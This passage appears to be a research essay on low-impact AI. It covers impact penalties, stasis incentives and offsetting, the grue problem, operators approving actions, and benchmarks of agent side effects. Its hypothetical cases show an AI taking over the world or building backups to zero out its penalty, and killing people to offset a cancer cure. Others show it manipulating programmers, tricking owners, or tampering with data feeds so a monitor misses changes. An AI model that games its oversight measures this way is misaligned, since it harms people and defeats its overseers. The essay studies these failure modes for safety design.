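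This depends on the baseline. Compared with a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on, even an idle AI changes the weather, because its circuits warm the air. An AI that could foresee the results would predict a deviation of about 0.9 from doing nothing, so seizing the world would be its best plan at every μ. The sealed box that Armstrong and Levinstein recommend hides the AI from people, but it would also have to keep the AI's heat from reaching the air. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against measures of counterfactual difference and agents that can predict chaotic systems very well, and much weaker against a predictive measure applied to an agent with ordinary foresight.

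Arbital calls the general problem a stasis incentive and gives several examples:

- The AI alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken no action.
- The AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state.
- While painting some cars, the AI quietly sets up a weather-control system, so that its later tasks will not disturb the weather again.

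If building the weather-control system incurs a penalty of 0.5 but reduces the penalty on every later task by 0.01, an AI that adds up its penalties across tasks gains from building it after 50 later tasks. An AI that considers only its present task has no such motive.

The agent that interfered with the diner in the toy sushi restaurant showed a mild form of stasis. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports this behavior under both relative reachability and attainable utility penalties when the baseline is the starting state.

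Offsetting is a narrower version, in which the agent cancels the intended results of its own task. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual death statistics constant. In a city where 8,000 people die each year, 2,000 of them from cancer, the cure would reduce deaths to 6,000. If the AI kills 2,000 other people, the total stays at 8,000 and the penalty on total deaths is zero. In Filan's milder example, an AI paints a car pink and then tricks the owner into not noticing, because the owner's surprise would otherwise spread to other people and computers.

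Lindner and colleagues list offsetting among the problems of comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing, along with chaos and the possibility that doing nothing is unsafe. Comparing each action only with skipping that action removes much of the motive to offset. Once the agent has cured cancer, the lower death rate is part of the new baseline, so killing people to raise it again would count as a new impact.

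But sometimes an agent should cancel its own effects. In a test case that Filan credits to Adam Gleave, an AI has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up and leak radiation unless the AI adds the safety features. When the baseline is what would happen if the AI stopped now, it includes the leak, so preventing the leak counts as an impact.

A baseline of inaction also fails if another AI would step in. Armstrong noticed that two AIs with the same task could each reason that they had no impact because the other would do the work anyway. Arbital adds that an AI could build such a backup itself. Taking over the world would then lead to almost the same outcome as doing nothing, so the penalty for a takeover would be close to zero. A baseline in which nobody turned on the original AI would avoid this problem, because the backup would not exist there, but under that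 baseline even an idle AI has something to cancel.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others. They call this a patch for one problem, and warn that people who keep patching an idea will stop when they can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

### Harm inside a cell

The measure does not penalize the murders that offset the cancer cure, because a year with 8,000 ordinary deaths is in the same cell as a year with 8,000 deaths that include 2,000 murders. Recording the causes of death would put the two years in different cells, but the AI could then look for some other harm that the recorded variables still omit.

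Groupings that are good enough for accidents can fail badly against an agent that searches. Suppose a cell contains a million microstates, all equally likely in the baseline, and one of them is a catastrophe. An agent that doesn't care which microstate occurs will cause the catastrophe one time in a million. An agent that slightly prefers the catastrophe and can choose the microstate will cause it every time. Both agents get the same score because the cell's probability is the same. The second agent can therefore exert about 20 bits of control, measured by KL divergence, without affecting its score.

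Armstrong admitted in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while hardly changing any country's GDP. He thought it more plausible that the AI would keep its measurements of GDP unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein would reply that the penalty only has to catch the AI before it gains control. To gain control undetected, the AI would have to leave every variable undisturbed at every stage.

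A rough calculation shows how much their reply depends on the variables being unrelated. Suppose each way of taking over has a 10% chance of disturbing any given variable.

| Variables on the list | Chance that a plan disturbs none of them | Undetected plans expected among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100, all independent | 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.00003 | 27 |
| 1,000, all independent | 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | practically 0 |
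| 1,000, in ten groups that always change together | 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35 | about 350,000 |

With enough independent variables, even a very thorough search would find no way to exploit the grouping. But a billion variables would give little protection if they all reached the AI's model through the same few data feeds, because interfering with those feeds would hide changes in all of them at once. The designers would also need a formula that responds when a single variable changes. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over cells does not reliably do so, because unpredictable variables shrink it.

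The reply seems reasonable for an AI that starts with a small factory and would need materials, energy and helpers to take over the world. It is less convincing for an AI that already runs power grids or trades on stock exchanges, which has less left to acquire. It also does not cover harms that require no takeover. An agent that poisons one person, or replaces cancer deaths with murders, may never do anything that the macro-variables would reveal.

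Similar problems arise if the designers group the agent's actions as well as their results. During the 2012 discussion, one participant considered an AI that avoids a huge penalty by staying within the cell defined as "no action". If that cell ignores details such as exactly when the AI displays its output, the AI can use the timing to pursue its other goals while appearing to do nothing.

The coarsest option that Armstrong and Levinstein discuss ignores which worlds are probable and compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their variance and number of peaks. The idea is that a powerful AI would concentrate probability on the few futures it wants, whereas without the AI it would be spread over many. They recognize that the AI might optimize the world for its own goal and still produce a distribution with the right shape.

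They also propose a penalty that does without cells. It takes a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and asks how much it matters to any of them that the AI is on:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|, over all u′ in 𝒰 and all sets of facts S

Here X means that the AI is on, and the facts in S are compatible with its being on or off. A utility function that counts murders would detect the 2,000 murders even though total deaths stayed the same, but only if 𝒰 contains such a function. Including a function that rewards a particular arrangement of air molecules could make the penalty saturate again if the AI can predict the arrangement. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a set that probably includes what people actually value, plus a variety of other functions in case of loopholes.

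## Whether a grouping can be justified without human values

An impact measure would be most useful if it did not depend on human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full. Arbital describes the hope that an instruction to have fewer side effects may have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects has no such core, and it fails once the AI can do something that nobody thought to include. But the same entry holds that the choice of variables itself depends on values, because which ones matter is complicated and the facts do not settle it. Two people can agree on every physical fact about a room and still disagree about whether an agent should preserve the vase or the pattern of dust on the shelf.

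### Large changes that nobody minds

Naiff and Goel discuss an example that Armstrong gave in 2021. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that within a billion years the planets' orbits will deviate significantly, by amounts it can estimate. Compared with the mass this displaces, killing every human being is trivial. Counting only predictable effects doesn't help, because Armstrong assumes that the AI can predict the deviations. (Real orbits are chaotic over such long periods, but the argument does not depend on planets.)

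Suppose we measure impact by multiplying the mass an agent moves by the distance it moves it, and count only the direct effects.

| What the agent does | Mass × distance (kg·m) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the Earth by one meter | 6 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Moves 500,000 tonnes of rock one kilometer from a quarry | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |
| Kills everyone, so that each body falls one meter | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8 billion |

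The quarry gets the same score as the end of humanity. An AI with this measure would even have a reason to kill everyone if that helped it put the Earth back on course. But a planet's position is not an artificial variable, because it obeys simple laws and affects distant objects. Tests such as lumpability and natural latents would therefore probably identify planets before people.

Dividing each change by the variable's normal variation puts all variables on the same scale without using human values, but it makes the problem worse. In the city where about 8,000 people die each year, with a standard deviation of 89, one murder raises the expected total by 0.011 standard deviations. If an agent can predict the Earth's position with a standard deviation of one meter and shifts it by ten meters, the change is ten standard deviations, about 900 times as large.

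People also want some large changes. Arbital notes that curing cancer raises the world's population, and that painting cars pink makes their owners gasp. Neither effect should count against the AI, but making the pink paint out of self-replicating machines should. The entry considers separating these effects without values by exempting whatever most ways of completing the task would cause. Most ways of painting a car lead the owner to notice, and very few lead to replicating machines. But the exemption would also cover a radiation leak if a typical shutdown of a nuclear plant caused one, and an AI shutting down the plant should prevent the leak. The obvious difference is that people welcome some consequences and dread others, but an AI that needs to know which is which loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

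### Artificial categories

It is hard to write a purely formal rule that excludes even absurd groupings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented category "grue" illustrates the difficulty. An object is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that the emeralds nobody has seen are blue.

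Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions time, but the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain that green's definition would too if one started with different color words. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and someone has observed it before now, or if it is green and no one has. People who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", which has the same form as our definition of grue.

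Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this problem with a plan to deflect an asteroid with a laser. Two AIs each supply one coordinate, and each has to keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is off. On that assumption the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. The plan breaks down if the AIs can move around and see each other. One would then have to extend the concept of low impact that each AI learned from the case where the other is off to the case where it is on. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" agrees with the intended concept in every case the AI has considered, and Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule such concepts out.

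Some philosophers reply that green is a more natural property than grue. Pruss (2021) objects that green is far from natural too. Roughly, a green object gives off or reflects light with a strong enough peak at around 540 nanometers. But a red LED looks white when it is off, so the definition also needs a complex account of normal conditions. A threshold of naturalness strict enough to exclude grue might therefore also exclude green.

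Armstrong tried a different approach in the blog post *grue bleen and natural categories*. People can see that an object is green without knowing the date, but they cannot tell whether it is grue. For a category Z and a condition X, such as "the date is before 2030", he proposed calculating

log [P(X and Z) P(not X and not Z) / (P(X and not Z) P(not X and Z))]

after each piece of evidence one might find. Z is natural, given X, if the result is always the same.

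Suppose an object is equally likely to be green or blue, the date is equally likely to be before or after 2030, and a quick look makes us 90% sure of the color. If Z is "green", the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 whichever color we see. If Z is "green before 2030 and blue afterward", the ratio is 81 when the object looks green and 1/81 when it looks blue, so this second category fails the test.

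It does so only because our eyes detect color and not grueness. In the companion post *green emeralds grue diamonds*, Armstrong imagines a planet with green suns and a blue one, where diamonds glow green or blue depending on which suns are up. Its inhabitants find grue basic and useful and bleen absurd, while on another planet bleen is natural. Armstrong accepts that real evidence will never give a perfectly constant result, since somebody can always write a sentence about grue objects, and he sees no principled way to decide how much variation to allow.

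*The New Riddle of Induction*, another blog post, argues that a neutral perspective exists and that an agent can be fairly confident of having it. That may well be enough to exclude grue, but an impact measure would need more, because planetary orbits pass any reasonable test of naturalness.

### Who is born

Population size and personal identity are both natural ways to group outcomes, and they disagree about one of the commonest butterfly effects, a change in who is born. Suppose a delivery robot briefly holds up traffic in a city where 10,000 children are born each year. The table compares the world with the agent to the world without it at the end of a year. (For simplicity, the killing in the second row does not affect any other births.)

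| What the agent does | Change in population | People alive in only one of the two worlds | Existing people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up traffic, so that 10,000 different children are born | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Kills one resident and arranges one extra birth | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Halves the number of births and changes who the other children are | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

Different ways of grouping outcomes give different results for a murder, a traffic delay and a collapse in births. A measure that tracks only population size misses the murder. One that tracks which people exist ranks the traffic delay as the largest impact of the three. One that counts only the deaths of existing people misses the collapse in births.

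A predictive measure removes the first row if nobody can foresee which children will be born. An agent that can foresee this needs another rule. Using the first and third columns together gives answers that most people would accept, but it relies on the moral assumption that killing someone matters in a way that replacing one possible child with another does not. Physics gives no reason to treat the two differently, and Naiff and Goel remark that the difficulty extends to moral philosophy in general.

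### Getting by with less

The case so far shows that a grouping needs some information about human values, but not that it needs all of it. Several proposals try to keep the amount small.

Armstrong and Levinstein use so many crude variables that none has to capture exactly what people care about. Naiff and Goel add that the measure has to be accurate only for changes small enough to be allowed. Beyond that limit, it only needs to show that the agent has gone too far, so it can tolerate more error than a full account of human values.

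The Moon, their example of a crude proxy, would give no false alarms, because its disappearance would affect things people care about. Safety requires the converse, that any large change in something people care about will also change some proxy. The Moon fails this test because killing everyone would not move it. So although crude variables spare designers from defining welfare or consent, designers still need to know which harms would change the variables, and how large a change in each variable should count.

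A different reply is that people agree more about the size of an impact than about its value. As Naiff and Goel put it, Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland a large impact, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. This point is strong because it removes the most contentious part of the problem, deciding whether a change is an improvement, and covers the catastrophes that people most want to prevent.

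It works less well for smaller matters. Naiff and Goel themselves mention that private blasphemy seems grave to a believer and trivial to somebody who has lost their faith. The two disagree about the size of the impact as well as its value.

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how far people agree about the impact of actions in phone apps. Sixteen trained annotators rated what would happen if an AI agent carried out various actions, with two people rating each one. An action had minimal impact if they would let the agent do it without asking, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it, and significant impact if they would want to do it themselves. The first two annotators gave the same overall level 95% of the time. They agreed much less often on how reversible an action was (55.5%) and what the user intended (51.6%).

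The 95% figure may be misleadingly high, because most of the recordings came from two older collections of mostly browsing and searching, in which annotators rated only 2% and 8% of the actions as having more than minimal impact. Zhang and colleagues also report that some annotators who agreed about an action's features still disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant. And the scale measures how willing people are to delegate, which is already a value judgment.

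Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule. If d_A and d_B are the impacts that persons A and B assign to a change, the agent uses

d = max(d_A, d_B)

so that an act counts as large if anyone finds it large. Nobody then has to decide who is right. But the rule becomes stricter as more people join. If each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting to some harmless act, the chance that at least one objects is 63% among 1,000 people and 99.995% among 10,000. With the whole world on the panel, the penalty would saturate again. One could require objections from at least 1% of people, but this removes the protection from smaller minorities. The rule also assumes a common scale, because someone who scores impacts out of 100 will always outvote someone who scores them out of 10. So it replaces a judgment about what matters with judgments about whose opinion counts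 and how much.

### Asking the operators

An imperfect measure may still be good enough for Arbital's fallback, in which the AI asks its operators about the largest effects of its plan. The measure then only has to pick out every effect an ordinary person would call large, so that the operators hear about it. It doesn't have to distinguish good effects from bad.

This tolerates many of the errors described above. If the shift in the Earth's orbit is first on the list and the death of everyone is second, the operators can ignore the first and veto the second. But if the list ranks effects by mass displaced, they may have to read past every quarry, river and cargo ship before they get to the deaths. The operators make the value judgment instead of the formula, but the formula still has to be close enough to their values to list the important effects early enough for them to find.

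Experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests that this reach is limited. The agent used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. Hyrax's *claude code auto mode default august 14* describes a test in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automated classifier caught 89%. The reviewers' detection rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

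Outside the test, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But they are consistent with operators paying more attention to one summary than to a long series of questions, which favors Arbital's ranked list over approval of each step.

### Language models as judges

Anthropic has since handed most of this reviewing to software. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. OpenAI also relies on its models' judgment. Under its *our approach to the model spec*, a model should fill in the details of vague instructions while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", but the document gives no formula for what counts as a side effect.

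Models did poorly in early tests of such judgment. Zhang and colleagues asked five models to predict the annotators' impact ratings for 209 recorded actions. The best result, 58% accuracy, came from a version of GPT-4 given the researchers' categories and worked examples. Always answering "moderate" would have been almost as accurate, at 49%. The models often overestimated impact. GPT-4, for instance, rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

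Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 recordings of agents using websites and note whether any unnecessary action could have had unintended side effects. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, answered the same question, the experts had flagged only about 7% of the recordings it flagged. In its most sensitive setting, it found 76% of the experts' cases but raised about 13 false alarms for each correct one, so many that an operator would soon stop reading the flags.

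Newer judges are better, partly because their designers have made more of the value judgments in advance. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that makes a separate pass through each recording to look for unrequested actions with "material" side effects, and lowers the agent's score according to how serious they are. Its verdicts on overall success agree with people's as often as people agree with each other, but this result doesn't cover side effects alone. The researchers assumed that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6 but not for buying a warranty they hadn't asked for, which is sensible but is still an assumption about what people mind.

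Other researchers try to avoid such assumptions by testing for violations of explicit permissions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks each run against fixed rules and finds that 15.2% caused collateral damage. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the user's request was ambiguous and agents had to work out for themselves what was authorized. It averaged 8.4% in the other kinds of task. The rules are objective once somebody has specified what the user authorized, and specifying that takes a value judgment. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) finds that a benchmark cannot get around this by stating the permitted scope in the prompt, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the text instead of inferring the boundary.

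Two recent benchmarks for programming agents show how much the grouping can vary even here. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts unrequested draft and test files as violations and finds them in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) excludes trivial outcomes without credible consequences for matters such as safety, confidentiality or the user's control. Its criteria also include whether an outcome violates a "normal" expectation under a "reasonable" reading of the instructions. A forgotten test file would therefore usually count as misbehavior only in the first benchmark. People had to decide whether such a file mattered, even though a program can check whether it exists.

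### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Instead of writing such rules, designers could train an AI on people's ratings of impact. Naiff and Goel suggest doing this after the AI has learned how the world works, so that it can connect its actions and their results with the ratings. They regard ChatGPT as an early example, since its developers trained it to decline certain conversations, which is a way of doing nothing. They warn that a model might learn to manipulate the check. Under this method, the raters' values determine the cells without anyone having to define them, and the AI has to extend those values to cases that nobody rated.

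The extension can fail when the AI revises its model of the world. Arbital gives the example of a measure that adds up the movements of atoms. If the AI concludes that the world contains only quarks and no atoms, the total drops to zero whatever the AI does. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses the general problem of carrying a concept into a new theory, as physicists had to do with mass when they adopted special relativity.

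Suppose an AI with a Newtonian model has learned from ratings not to change the amount of matter in a sealed flask. In relativity, heating the contents adds mass. Bringing a cup of water to the boil adds about a billionth of a gram, although the number of atoms stays the same. "Amount of matter" could now mean either mass or the number of atoms. The ratings do not determine which, because the two always changed together in the AI's earlier model.

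Naiff and Goel propose training a separate impact classifier, so that learning from the ratings does not alter the AI's model of the world. This doesn't protect the classifier from later discoveries. The grue problem arises here in practice, because ratings that people gave while an AI was weak fit the concepts "harmless" and "harmless as long as the AI is weak" equally well. People could distinguish the two only by rating what a stronger AI does, and they would have to collect those ratings while they could still correct that AI.
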